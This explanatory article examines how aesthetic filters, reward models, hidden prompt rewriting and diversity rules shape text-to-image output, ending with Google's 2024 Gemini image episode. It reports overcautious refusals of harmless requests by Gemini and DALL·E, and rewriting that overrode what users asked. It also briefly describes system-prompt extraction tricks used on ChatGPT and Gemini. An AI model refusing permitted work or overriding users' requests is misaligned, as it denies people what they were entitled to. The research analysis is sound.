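Once every picture has a score, a threshold does the selecting. Schuhmann published subsets at several thresholds:

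| Minimum score | Pictures kept | Share of pictures with English captions |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

The first version of Stable Diffusion learned from the subset with scores of 5 or more. LAION looked at samples and justified this cut-off informally, writing that everything above 5 seemed clearly good "from an aesthetic point of view". Researchers often use the much smaller 6.5 subset to refine models or test new methods.

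A high cut-off magnifies the effect of small differences in average score. For example, two equally large groups of pictures might have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with the second group's average a fifth of a standard deviation higher. A cut-off at the first group's average would admit 50% of the first group and 58% of the second. A cut-off that admits only about one in 2,000 of the first group would admit twice as many from the second. A slight bias in the raters' taste can therefore have a large effect on a small, highly selected dataset.

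### What the predictor rewards

Taylor and colleagues tested the predictor on three collections. The first was LAION's own set of 1.2 billion pictures with scores of at least 4.5. They wanted to know whether certain words turned up unusually often in the captions of pictures that reached 6.5, and measured this with *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI:

PMI = log (share of selected captions with the word / share of all captions with the word)

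Suppose a collection has a million captions, 50,000 of which (5%) contain the word "garden", and the threshold selects 1,000 pictures. By chance, about 50 of the selected captions would mention a garden. If 100 do, that is twice the expected number, and the PMI is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. If only 25 do, the PMI is about −0.69. A PMI of zero means that the word has no connection with selection.

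"Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the identity words the researchers checked, so pictures with those words in their captions passed more often than expected by chance. Pictures whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often. Words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians scored higher than words for Jews and Muslims, and words for Asian and African people scored higher than words for Latino, Caucasian and European people.

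That last result does not show that the predictor gives low scores to pictures of white people. Taylor and colleagues point out that captions often don't mention whiteness, much as Salvaggio's "wedding" doesn't mention that the couple are a man and a woman. A portrait of a white woman may be captioned just "woman". The word counts therefore describe pictures whose captions name a group, which may be unrepresentative of the pictures that show it.

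The researchers also warn against interpreting PMI without the absolute numbers. "White" and "Latino" had the same score, −0.95, but "white" appeared 9,617 times in the selected captions and "Latino" 26 times. (Many of the uses of "white" may describe a dress or a wall.) "Gay" appeared in 102 selected captions, "transgender" in nine and "non-binary" in none, compared with 15,706 for "woman" or "women". A high count does not always benefit the group, since a model that has seen more pictures of women may also be better at making abusive ones.

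The second test used 249,351 pictures of objects in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5. These are the results for seven of the museum's nineteen departments:

| Department | Pictures | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
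| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

Sixty of the 177 works were Japanese woodblock prints. Two Japanese landscape artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige, together made 55 of the 177. Taylor and colleagues use the term "imperial gaze" for judging art by white, Western taste, and they note that Western artists have long admired Japanese prints.

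The table also suggests that the predictor gives high scores to flat, realistic pictures, which the researchers accept as part of the explanation. European sculpture has almost the same median as the art of Africa, the Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art comes last. If the predictor simply favoured the West, marble statues and Greek vases should have done better. A threshold of 6 still affects traditions unequally, because one that consists mainly of carving, weaving or metalwork loses nearly everything, whereas Europe keeps its paintings.

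The third test used 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. Nearly all of them are pictures, which removed most of that difficulty. Median scores were 5.97 for cityscapes, 5.90 for portraits and 5.87 for landscapes, but 4.94 for abstract paintings. Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, did best, with 208 of 214 works scoring 6.5 or above. Picasso had one out of 762, and Dalí and Warhol had none. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor is closer to a measure of photorealism than of beauty. They trace this to its training pictures, most of which were photographs.

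The further claim that the predictor reproduces the male gaze of Western art rests mainly on the caption words and on the fact that one man made the final choices. The WikiArt scores fit this claim less well. Only three of 1,923 nude paintings reached 6.5, so nudity is probably not what raises the scores of pictures of women. A tendency to score portraits highly might explain much of the increase.

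An experiment with skin tone supports the photorealism reading. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened or darkened the skin in pictures in small steps, changing nothing else. On 54 computer-generated faces, darker skin raised the predictor's score. On 210 real photographs, the effect reversed and was less than one-sixth as large. The unedited photographs generally scored near the top, and changes in either direction lowered the score. An audit that used only generated faces would have found a strong preference for dark skin that mostly disappears in photographs. Skin lightness is only one part of how people perceive race, though, so the experiment doesn't settle how the predictor treats racial groups.

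### Whose ratings shape the final tuning

A beauty score affects what a model sees in training. Tuning to human preferences acts on what the model draws. The team behind Alibaba's portrait reward asked people for scores from 1 to 5, but many projects show raters several pictures for the same prompt and ask which is best. A reward model then learns to give each picture a number r, so that the gap between two numbers predicts the choice. A common formula is

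probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters choose A 60 times in 100, the reward model scores A about 0.4 higher than the alternative, whatever the raters' reasons were. With enough tuning, the image generator would produce A almost every time, even though raters chose it only 60% of the time. Partly for this reason, developers usually limit how far tuning can change the generator.

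Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether a face's attractiveness affects how people rank images. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Of the two real faces in a set, participants tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher. They did so even when told to judge only image quality, though the effect was larger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

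Reward models trained on such choices showed the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues altered 40 facial features one at a time and found that "attractive" was most strongly linked to the score in four of five reward models. The exception was ImageReward, whose raters were told to consider the match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. Raters for Pick-a-Pic, another widely used dataset, were told to click the image "you personally prefer". Five models are too few to prove that the wording made the difference, but the participants' rankings also suggest that it did.

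When the researchers tuned an early Stable Diffusion model with one of the other reward models, its faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. They also asked another model, PixArt-α, for "a photo of an unattractive face" and used the reward model to improve the result. The average attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the reward overrode an explicit request. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that reward models also give deliberately ugly art lower scores, even when the user asked for it.

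The evidence on sex is less uniform. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, examined pairs of pictures from two large sets of ratings, where one picture showed a man and the other a woman doing the same thing. Raters more often chose the man for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2, but more often chose the woman for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. A developer who switched from one set to the other could reverse the direction of the bias without intending to. White people were the most preferred ethnic group in both sets, at 43% and 40%, although these shares must depend partly on how many white people the pictures showed.

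In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how a picture changes when it is heavily optimised for a reward model's score. They started with pictures of, for example, an Asian doctor, used only the prompt "a photo of a doctor", and adjusted the starting noise to raise the score. With the reward model HPS, 89% of the people who had not looked white at the start looked white at the end. The figure was 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP, which learned from web captions rather than preference ratings, so part of this shift may come from web data. PickScore, the reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic, raised the share of sexualised pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

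This is a stress test, and ordinary tuning may change pictures less, but it does show the direction in which tuning shifts them. It also shows that removing one kind of bias from a reward model may not remove another. ImageReward was the least affected by attractiveness but among the worst for race.

Changing the raters would help only if the developer knew which raters to ask. *CulturalFrames* (2025) collected three ratings for each of 3,637 generated pictures based on prompts from ten countries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the raters' agreement about image quality was only 0.28. Their overall scores were more closely related to how well the picture matched the prompt than to how it looked, so rewarding a model for generally attractive pictures would have served these raters poorly.

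*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) shows how much a particular group's taste can differ from general taste. The researchers worked with an organisation of blind and partially sighted people in Kenya and with two organisations of people of short stature, one in Kenya and one in the United States. The Kenyan blind organisation wanted pictures of blind students in education and work, because many people there think schooling them is pointless. A leader from each community rated generated pictures, and the researchers compared these ratings with automatic scores. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, HPSv2, a general preference model, reached 0.14, 0.02 and 0.17 for the three groups. Models trained on each leader's ratings, at most about 300 per leader, reached 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50.

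The improvement for the Kenyan blind organisation was modest, and each model reflects one person's ratings, even if that person consulted the community first. But a model trained on a few hundred ratings from the right person came closer to what each group wanted than a general model trained on a very large number of other people's comparisons.

### What outsiders can no longer check

OpenAI's account of DALL·E 2 gave the percentage by which a filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman". Its 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has one paragraph on training data, which lists public internet material, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers, and mentions filtering for quality and safety. OpenAI gives no amounts, languages, thresholds or description of the people whose judgements it used. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, has become similarly vague.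 Taylor and colleagues quote its description of the data for a 2024 version as "a wide variety of data", including synthetic and filtered public material. They suspect that lawsuits and criticism of LAION made developers more secretive.

Taylor and colleagues could compare selected pictures with rejected ones because LAION had published the captions and scores. They still struggled to find the logo ratings until an unlisted video turned up in LAION's public chat server. Nobody can make the same comparison for a current commercial generator. Such a generator may use a different predictor or none, so its images don't necessarily reflect the preferences built into LAION's predictor.

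Counting what appears in a generator's pictures does not show why it appears. If a new generator mostly draws young, pretty faces, the reason could be stock photography in the training data, a beauty threshold, the raters' preferences or later rewriting of the prompt.

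## What happens to a request before the picture is drawn?

In products with prompt revision, a language model rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it. The image model's training data then shapes what it draws from the prompt it is given.

### What the language model adds

OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for programmers, includes a short example. A program asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, and the request goes through these steps:

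1. The program sends the request to a general language model, such as GPT-5.5.
2. The language model writes a new prompt, in which the cat hugs the otter, the otter wears the scarf, and both animals are "cute and friendly" in a heartwarming style.
3. The image model draws a picture from the new prompt.
4. The program gets back the picture, with the new prompt in a separate field.

The original wording did not make clear which animal had the scarf, and the language model chose the otter. It also added a mood that the request had not specified. OpenAI explains the step only as a way to improve performance. One likely reason is that many image models learn from long, detailed captions, as *Lens* did, and so get little training on prompts of two or three words.

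The additions matter more when the request involves people. Urman and colleagues published some of the revised prompts they collected. For "a family", the prompt sent to OpenAI's DALL·E 3 described a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black teenage girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. For "a couple", the prompt sent to Google's Imagen 4 described a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset. This last prompt follows the pattern of Salvaggio's wedding captions, except that a language model specified the man and the woman.

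Programmers can read the revised prompt only as long as the company allows it. Around March 2026, Elon Musk's xAI began returning an empty field in place of the revised prompt, so Urman and colleagues had to leave its generator out of their study.

### Adding words for diversity

OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, published on 18 July 2022, announced a new technique for showing a wider range of people. It applied to prompts that described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked. In its own evaluation, users became 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave no starting figure, so the share who said this could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

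A user found strong evidence of the method the same day. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts how Andy Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". The obvious explanation is that OpenAI's software was adding these words to the end of some prompts. The image model would then have received something like "a sign that spells black woman" and drawn it literally. Coincidence is unlikely, because Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, said in a news report kept by the AI Incident Database that generated pictures rarely contained readable words that were not in the prompt.

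Offert and Phan object that OpenAI altered users' requests instead of fixing the model. Without the hidden words, the model still produced mostly white people, and the additions concealed this. They are right that anyone who got around the additions would still get the old default. But they go too far in writing that only blunt solutions of this kind can interrupt it. Reweighting the training pictures changes the model itself, and OpenAI had done this for the same generator to undo the effects of its filter.

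For DALL·E 3, OpenAI wrote its aims as instructions to the language model. In December 2023 Derek Leben asked ChatGPT to repeat all the text before his message, and it returned a list of rules. Conitzer and Leben published extracts in February 2024. One rule required the language model to state the descent and gender of every person in a picture. Under this rule, the people in a given occupation should not all have the same gender or race, and the language model was to use all possible descents, such as Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White, with "EQUAL probability". The rule also banned the words "various" and "diverse", presumably because they would have left the choice to the image model.

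Choosing each person's descent separately has an odd effect on groups. Suppose the language model picked at random from the six examples. The chance that all five members of a family had the same descent would be

6 × (1/6)⁵ = 1/1,296

Families with a single background would almost disappear from the pictures, although they are the usual kind in most of the world. The examples also include both "Caucasian" and "White", so a literal reading would make a third of all people white, and they leave out East Asians. OpenAI offered them only as examples, and a language model does not follow probabilities exactly, so the real proportions were probably different. (Whether equal shares are the right target at all is a separate question.)

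About a month later, Conitzer found that the rule was no longer in ChatGPT's instructions and that its removal had obviously affected the pictures. Conitzer and Leben could not say why OpenAI had removed it.

A similar rule seems to have survived in DALL·E 3's programming interface, where Urman and colleagues collected the description of the mixed family in January 2025, a year after the rule had disappeared from ChatGPT. When their prompts were about China, DALL·E 3's revisions added words such as Han, Uighur, Hui, Zhuang, Manchu and Tibetan unusually often. No ethnic groups appeared among the top words for China in the other two systems they tested. This looks like the result of an instruction to state each person's descent, though OpenAI has not confirmed it.

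### Why change the words and not the model?

To change the mix of people that an image model produces by itself, a developer has to alter the training data or the ratings and then retrain the model. Changing the revision step can take only a few sentences of ordinary English, and the new rule applies to every user's next request. An employee can therefore add or remove an embodied value by editing a few lines of text.

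An instruction is also easier to interpret than a trained network. Anyone who reads the words "EQUAL probability" can see what the developer wanted, whereas Pitt doubted that anyone could find a value by examining a blueprint. Conitzer and Leben count this in favour of such instructions, because the public can discuss and criticise a rule it can read. They add that OpenAI did not seem to have tried very hard to hide its instructions. Even so, Leben needed a trick to get them, and outsiders would not have learned that the rule was gone if Conitzer had not checked.

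By 15 February 2024, the instructions dealt mainly with copyright and the likenesses of real people. If a user asked for the style of an artist whose latest work was from after 1912, the language model had to replace the artist's name with three adjectives, a movement or period, and the artist's main medium. A request for a picture in the style of Frida Kahlo would therefore reach the image model without her name, so the method OpenAI had used to add variety could also remove something the user had asked for.

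### How revision treats different countries

The revisions that Urman and colleagues examined also had effects that developers probably did not ask for. Their 280 prompts described everyday subjects such as "a living room", with 20 prompts for each of 14 topics, including housing, politics, religion and fashion. People from 12 national backgrounds wrote the prompts together to avoid assuming a Western view of ordinary life.

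Each of the 280 prompts had a baseline version in English that named no country, and 31 versions that named a place and used a language spoken there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the researchers sent the resulting 8,960 versions, in 15 languages, to DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 and collected the revised texts.

They first measured *markedness*, or how far naming a country moved the revised prompt away from the baseline. A small language model turned each revised prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the score was

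markedness = 1 − cos(baseline, country)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a score of 0 means naming the country made no difference. The United States had the lowest average score in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest average, up to 0.47, and countries in the Middle East and North Africa were close behind.

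When a request named no country, the revisions were closest to those for the United States. Language may explain part of this, since both sets of prompts were in English. But it cannot explain the whole order, because Germany, with German prompts, came third, ahead of Australia and India, with English prompts. A living room in Finland should differ from one in Texas, so high markedness is not a fault in itself.

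The second measure, *flattening*, deals with what the language model added. The researchers listed the words that appeared in the revised prompt but not in the original, and removed place names. They then looked for distinctive words, meaning ones that turned up often for one country and rarely for the others. The score combines two proportions:

- prevalence = distinctive words / all the different words added for that country
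- spread = prompts that gained at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words / all prompts
- flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

For example, if 20% of the added words were distinctive and 90% of the prompts contained one of the top ten, the score would be (0.2 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.55. The highest score in the study was about that, for GPT-Image-1.5 on Finland with Swedish prompts. Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three systems and all three of its languages. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

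Urman and colleagues say that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, but an average of the two can be high when only one of them is. For the Swiss and Nordic prompts, prevalence was only 15% to 22%, while spread was 77% to 96%. Spread is more informative here because it means that the language model put snow, chalets or something similar into nearly every prompt, including those about advertising and politics.

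These words were among the ten most distinctive in all three systems:

| Country (language of the prompts) | Words added |
|---|---|
| Finland (Finnish) | snow, winter, pine, forest, Nordic |
| Switzerland (German) | Alps, chalet, snow, lake, meadow |
| Egypt (Arabic) | pyramid, palm, desert |
| Saudi Arabia (Arabic) | desert, palm, thobe, abaya, Islamic |
| Mexico (Spanish) | papel picado (cut-paper decorations), tacos, colonial |
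| India (English) | kurta, sari, rickshaw, marigold |
| United Kingdom (English) | Union Jack, double-decker, telephone |
| United States (English) | suburban |

The method produces a top ten for every country, so the existence of such a list is weak evidence of stereotyping. The researchers also decided which words counted as stereotypes. But they did find these words in revised prompts when the original request didn't call for them. DALL·E 3 revised a request for a person doing sports in Egypt to describe a runner beside the Nile with the pyramids behind. In a request for an opposition politician in Australia, it added the Sydney Opera House and a koala and dropped the word "opposition".

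DALL·E 3 sometimes refused to draw anything. It refused 72% of prompts about politics for China, 66% for Taiwan, 52% for Ukraine (with Ukrainian prompts) and 50% for Russia, compared with less than 17% for the English-speaking countries. The exact figures mean little because there were only 20 politics prompts per country and the language changed along with the country, but the gap is large. Taiwan is a democracy, so the type of government alone does not explain the gap. Imagen 4 refused nothing, and GPT-Image-1.5 refused less often than DALL·E 3 and without a strong pattern.

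### Do the added words change the pictures?

The pictures contained the same clichés. Depending on the system, 33% to 46% of the distinctive things in a country's pictures also appeared as distinctive words in the revised prompts for that country. This doesn't show that the revised prompts caused the clichés, because an image model might draw pyramids for Egypt even if the prompt didn't mention them.

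To separate the two, Urman and colleagues used SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev, the two image models without a revision step. They gave each model the original prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and then the versions that GPT-Image-1.5's language model had revised. They kept all other settings the same. A third model described every picture, and the researchers compared the descriptions.

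The revised prompts produced more strongly marked pictures for all four countries in Flux-2-Dev and for three of the four in SDXL Lightning. The exception was India, where the increase was too small to rule out chance. These are some of the words whose frequency in the descriptions changed:

| Country and image model | Word | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Flux-2-Dev | "jack" (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 39.8% |
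| United Kingdom, SDXL Lightning | "decker" | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| Australia, Flux-2-Dev | "desert" | 0% | 14.3% |
| United States, Flux-2-Dev | "suburban" | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| India, Flux-2-Dev | "kurta" | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| India, SDXL Lightning | "doorway" | 19.7% | 5.9% |
| India, SDXL Lightning | "unpaved" | 6.7% | 0% |

Only the prompt differed, so the revision must have caused these changes. Most pictures still contained none of the clichés, and even the Union Jack appeared in fewer than half of the British ones.

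The image models had stereotypes of their own. For India, they produced bindis, dhotis, curry and barefoot people from the original prompts. The revised prompts added marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (floor patterns made with coloured powder), while unpaved ground disappeared from SDXL Lightning's pictures. Revision seems to have replaced a poorer-looking India with a more festive one, which may be no closer to how most Indians live.

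The test covers four countries and uses only English prompts, which leaves out most of the places with the highest flattening scores. The researchers limited it this way because the language of a prompt can itself change the picture. They later added Switzerland, comparing prompts in its national languages with an English prompt and a revised English prompt. Revising the English prompt brought in lederhosen and fondue, while changing only the language brought in things like billboards and stovetops. This supports the main result, but only for one more country.

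The researchers used GPT-5.4-nano, a small language model, to write all the revised prompts in the test. A larger model might add fewer clichés. The image models in commercial products might also respond to the additions more or less strongly than the two tested.

### When the user had a particular picture in mind

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how revision affects people who know what they want. In December 2023 they showed each participant a picture and asked for prompts that would reproduce it as closely as possible. Their final analysis covers 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts. (An early version, *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*, gives the number as 1,891.)

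The researchers randomly assigned participants to DALL·E 2, to DALL·E 3 with its usual revision by GPT-4, or to DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged. Participants did not know that a language model might alter their prompts. They had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and those whose best picture ranked in the top fifth received an extra $8. To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten pictures from it, used CLIP to measure how similar each was to the target picture, and averaged the results.

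DALL·E 3 with revision mostly suppressed scored 0.0164 higher than DALL·E 2. With the usual revision, its lead was only 0.0069. Revision therefore removed

(0.0164 − 0.0069) / 0.0164 = 58%

of the benefit of the better model, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76%. The loss was small compared with the differences between individual results, at about 0.11 standard deviations. It may be an underestimate, because the hidden instruction did not stop all rewriting. When the researchers read the revised prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added details or changed phrases in ways that did not suit the task.

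Automatic revision may also have made it harder for people to learn how to write prompts, because someone who changes one word and gets a different picture can't tell whether that word or an unseen revision made the difference. About half of DALL·E 3's lead over DALL·E 2 came from how its users changed their prompts, mostly by writing longer and more detailed ones.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2025 with 1,857 people and a looser task. Participants designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. This time revision made no clear difference, with an estimated improvement of 3.2% (interval −5.6% to 12.1%). A language model judged the logos, so the result may not match what a client would choose.

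Together, the two experiments suggest that adding details to a prompt may help a user who has no particular picture in mind but can be a mistake for one who does. It is often hard to tell from a short prompt which is the case. Neither experiment was about diversity or stereotypes.

Users have complained about this since 2022, and *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) collects several of their reports. One person was making a storyboard with DALL·E 2, and a character's ethnicity changed from one picture to the next. Randomly added words would have that effect, because each new request could get different ones. In January 2024 a programmer asked DALL·E 3 for a picture of a child called Kate cooking with friends, and the revised prompt gave the children five different ethnic labels. The programmer wanted to know whether ethnicity could stay unspecified. It could not under the rule Leben had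 found a month earlier, which required the language model to state a descent for every person.

Users can try to fix this by adding words to the prompt, but that works only if the language model keeps them, and it dropped "opposition" from the Australian prompt. Google's Gemini had a more serious version of this problem in February 2024, when it varied the ethnicity of people even in historical scenes.

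## What went wrong with Gemini's pictures of people in 2024?

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini drew Black Founding Fathers and racially diverse Nazi German soldiers, and it refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google turned off the feature that generated pictures of people three weeks after introducing it, and took six months to start bringing it back. The company had wanted its generator to show a range of people, but building in that value led to pictures it did not want.

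### From launch to relaunch

- *Early February 2024.* Google added image generation to its chatbot, then still called Bard, using an image model named Imagen 2. On 8 February it renamed the chatbot Gemini and introduced a paid version at $20 a month, as SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) reports.
- *21 February.* Pictures of oddly diverse historical figures had spread on the social network X. Google replied there that Gemini's wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but was "missing the mark here".
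- *22 February.* Google paused all pictures of people.
- *23 February.* A senior vice president, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained what had happened.
- *27 February.* Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, wrote to staff that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which was "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more testing, including red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, published the full note.
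- *28 August.* Google announced that pictures of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* offered them first to paying users writing in English.
- *February 2025.* The feature began to reach users of the free version, as Li, in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, reported.

Pichai had pledged a relaunch within weeks, according to NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*.

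The Washington Post (2024) described some of the pictures. Asked for a portrait of a Founding Father of America, Gemini drew four men in colonial dress: a Native American in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with dark skin. It drew a Black woman and a man who wasn't white when asked for a Viking, and an Indian woman and a Black man when asked for a pope.

Some of these pictures were more wrong than others. The Catholic Church does not allow women to become pope, but several cardinals then considered likely to succeed Pope Francis were Black men from African countries. Archaeologists have also found evidence of Black people in Britain in the Viking age.

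Gemini did not always avoid drawing white people. Before the pause, a Post reporter tried six requests with no historical setting, including an engineer, a teacher and a good-looking man, and Gemini drew white people. It is unclear how often the errors happened, because six prompts are a small sample and people shared the viral pictures for being strange.

### The two faults that Google named

The first fault Raghavan identified was that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without accounting for requests where a range doesn't fit. Users around the world who ask for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may want to see people of several ethnicities. But someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an image that matches the request.

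According to Raghavan, the model also became much more cautious over time than Google intended, refusing harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. He did not explain why the problem had grown worse within three weeks.

Each fault made the other more of a problem. Users can normally correct an unsuitable default by adding a word to the prompt. But a user who asked for a medieval king, got an unsuitable picture, and tried again with "a white king" risked a refusal.

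OpenAI's image generator, like Google's, was overcautious. When GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race* asked DALL·E for a picture of an American soldier in the Second World War, DALL·E refused on the grounds that the picture might glorify or trivialise the war.

### What outsiders inferred about hidden instructions

Google confirmed that it had tuned the feature for variety but did not explain how. "Tuning" could mean training the image model further or giving new instructions to the software around it, and Google declined to answer the Post's questions.

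Many outsiders concluded that Gemini was adding words to users' prompts, as OpenAI had done since 2022. About two weeks before the pause, Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, published a prompt that got Gemini to reveal what it sent to the image model. According to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, he observed that the revised requests mentioned different ethnicities. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) mentions a similar claim by an X user and gives "South Asian" and "non-binary" as examples of the inserted terms.

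These accounts are fairly good evidence because they agree with each other and resemble the rule Leben had extracted from ChatGPT two months earlier. They are not proof, since a chatbot can generate a false account of its own instructions.

Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team and later became chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, suggested two possible mechanisms to The Washington Post. Gemini might have been adding terms to prompts at random, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it might have generated more pictures than it showed and put those of people with darker skin first. If it generated ten pictures, three of them of people with darker skin, and showed only the first four, the share of people with darker skin would rise from 30% to 75%.

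Reordering can only promote pictures that the image model has already drawn, and the model is unlikely to draw a Founding Father in a Native American headdress unless something in the prompt suggests it. Words added to the prompt therefore explain the viral pictures better, though Gemini could have used both methods.

### Mitchell's diagnosis

In an article for Time, Mitchell argued that Google had treated all requests the same way. In her view, Gemini should have had a component that worked out whether the user wanted a historical picture or a diverse one, and whether the request was ambiguous or malicious. To build one, developers first have to list the product's foreseeable uses, including misuses. Mitchell guessed that Google had given too little power to the people who are good at this. She had a personal stake, since Google had fired her after she co-wrote a report that warned of similar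 problems in language models.

Mitchell's tool for this work is a table of intended and unintended uses and users, which developers fill in with examples. The top row holds the cases where the system is most likely to do good, and the middle row holds those where it is most likely to do harm, though it can also have unexpected benefits there. The other cells tend to have mixed results. The developers then work out which errors are likely in each case and whether those errors mainly affect groups that already suffer discrimination. Mitchell thought Google had got this last step largely right, because it had foreseen the harm of showing too many white people, but had not thought through the uses.

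The table below applies the same idea to two requests, with invented examples.

| User and use | "A thirteenth-century English king" | "A doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Intended user, intended use | A teacher wants an illustration for a history lesson | A clinic wants pictures for a leaflet |
| Intended user, unintended use | A teacher offers the picture to the class as evidence of what the king looked like | A student counts the pictures to find out who works in medicine |
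| Unintended user, intended use | A young child wants a king for a story | A young child wants a doctor for a story |
| Unintended user, unintended use | A forger wants a fake manuscript painting to sell | A swindler wants a face for a clinic that doesn't exist |

Filling in just the top row of the table would have shown a developer that a rule that varies ethnicity improves the clinic's leaflet but spoils the teacher's illustration. The rest of the table is harder to act on. A theatre director who wants to cast the king from actors of all backgrounds might type the same words as the teacher, and a component that reads only the prompt cannot distinguish the two requests. The chatbot could ask which picture the user wants, or it could assume the historical one and let the director add a word to the prompt.

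An exception for historical requests would not cover every case either. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, point out that realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo need to show the mix of people who live in each city. Those requests are set in the present, and a request for "a pope" doesn't specify a period.

The Data Ethics Club, a discussion group, went through Mitchell's table in March 2024. Di Cara and Woodgate report in *Values in AI Image Systems* that the group thought it a good teaching tool that needed refining. Members wanted to combine it with a chart of who is responsible for each task, and to have groups fill it in together so it would not become one person's tick-box exercise. They also worried about what counts as accurate, since pictures based on the surviving record can repeat its errors, such as depicting Jesus as white.

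### Political bias, haste or careless testing?

Conservative commentators accused Google of bias against white people, and a later US government order cited the episode. Most of the errors did fit that accusation, and Gemini often failed to fulfill requests for pictures of white people. Some of its written answers suggested a similar bias. When asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, it replied that this was difficult to say definitively. The technology newsletter Stratechery called the results "ridiculous" because many of the pictures were about actual history, though it found Google's sensitivity about bias understandable for imaginary scenes.

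Google had made a choice about values. Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Gemini, wrote on 21 February that it would keep reflecting Google's global user base for open-ended prompts. There is much less evidence that anyone wanted to falsify history. It is hard to see what political purpose a racially mixed German army would serve, and critics on the other side of the debate complained that some of the pictures erased the history of racial and sexual discrimination. Albergotti wrote that, as far as he understood, nobody at Google had set out to make the pope a woman or the Vikings Black, though he named no sources. Baum and Villasenor note that Meta's image generator also drew diverse Founding Fathers. This makes explanations specific to Google less likely, but a political outlook shared by several technology companies could still be the cause.

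Poor testing is a better-supported explanation. Popes and Founding Fathers are obvious requests, and ordinary users found the errors within three weeks. Google's remedies also suggest that its earlier tests fell short. Raghavan promised extensive testing, Pichai promised robust evaluations, and Google mentioned improved test sets and red-teaming in its August announcement. Google has published too little about its tests to rule out that testers found the problem and managers released the product anyway.

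Google may have tested the image feature poorly because it was rushing to compete. An opinion piece excerpted by OODA Loop suggested that Google may have hurried because ChatGPT threatened its main business. Albergotti also thought that competition had forced Google to speed up, and the dates fit, since the image feature, the new name and the paid version all arrived within about a week. But the evidence is circumstantial, and neither writer identifies a test that Google skipped to meet a deadline.

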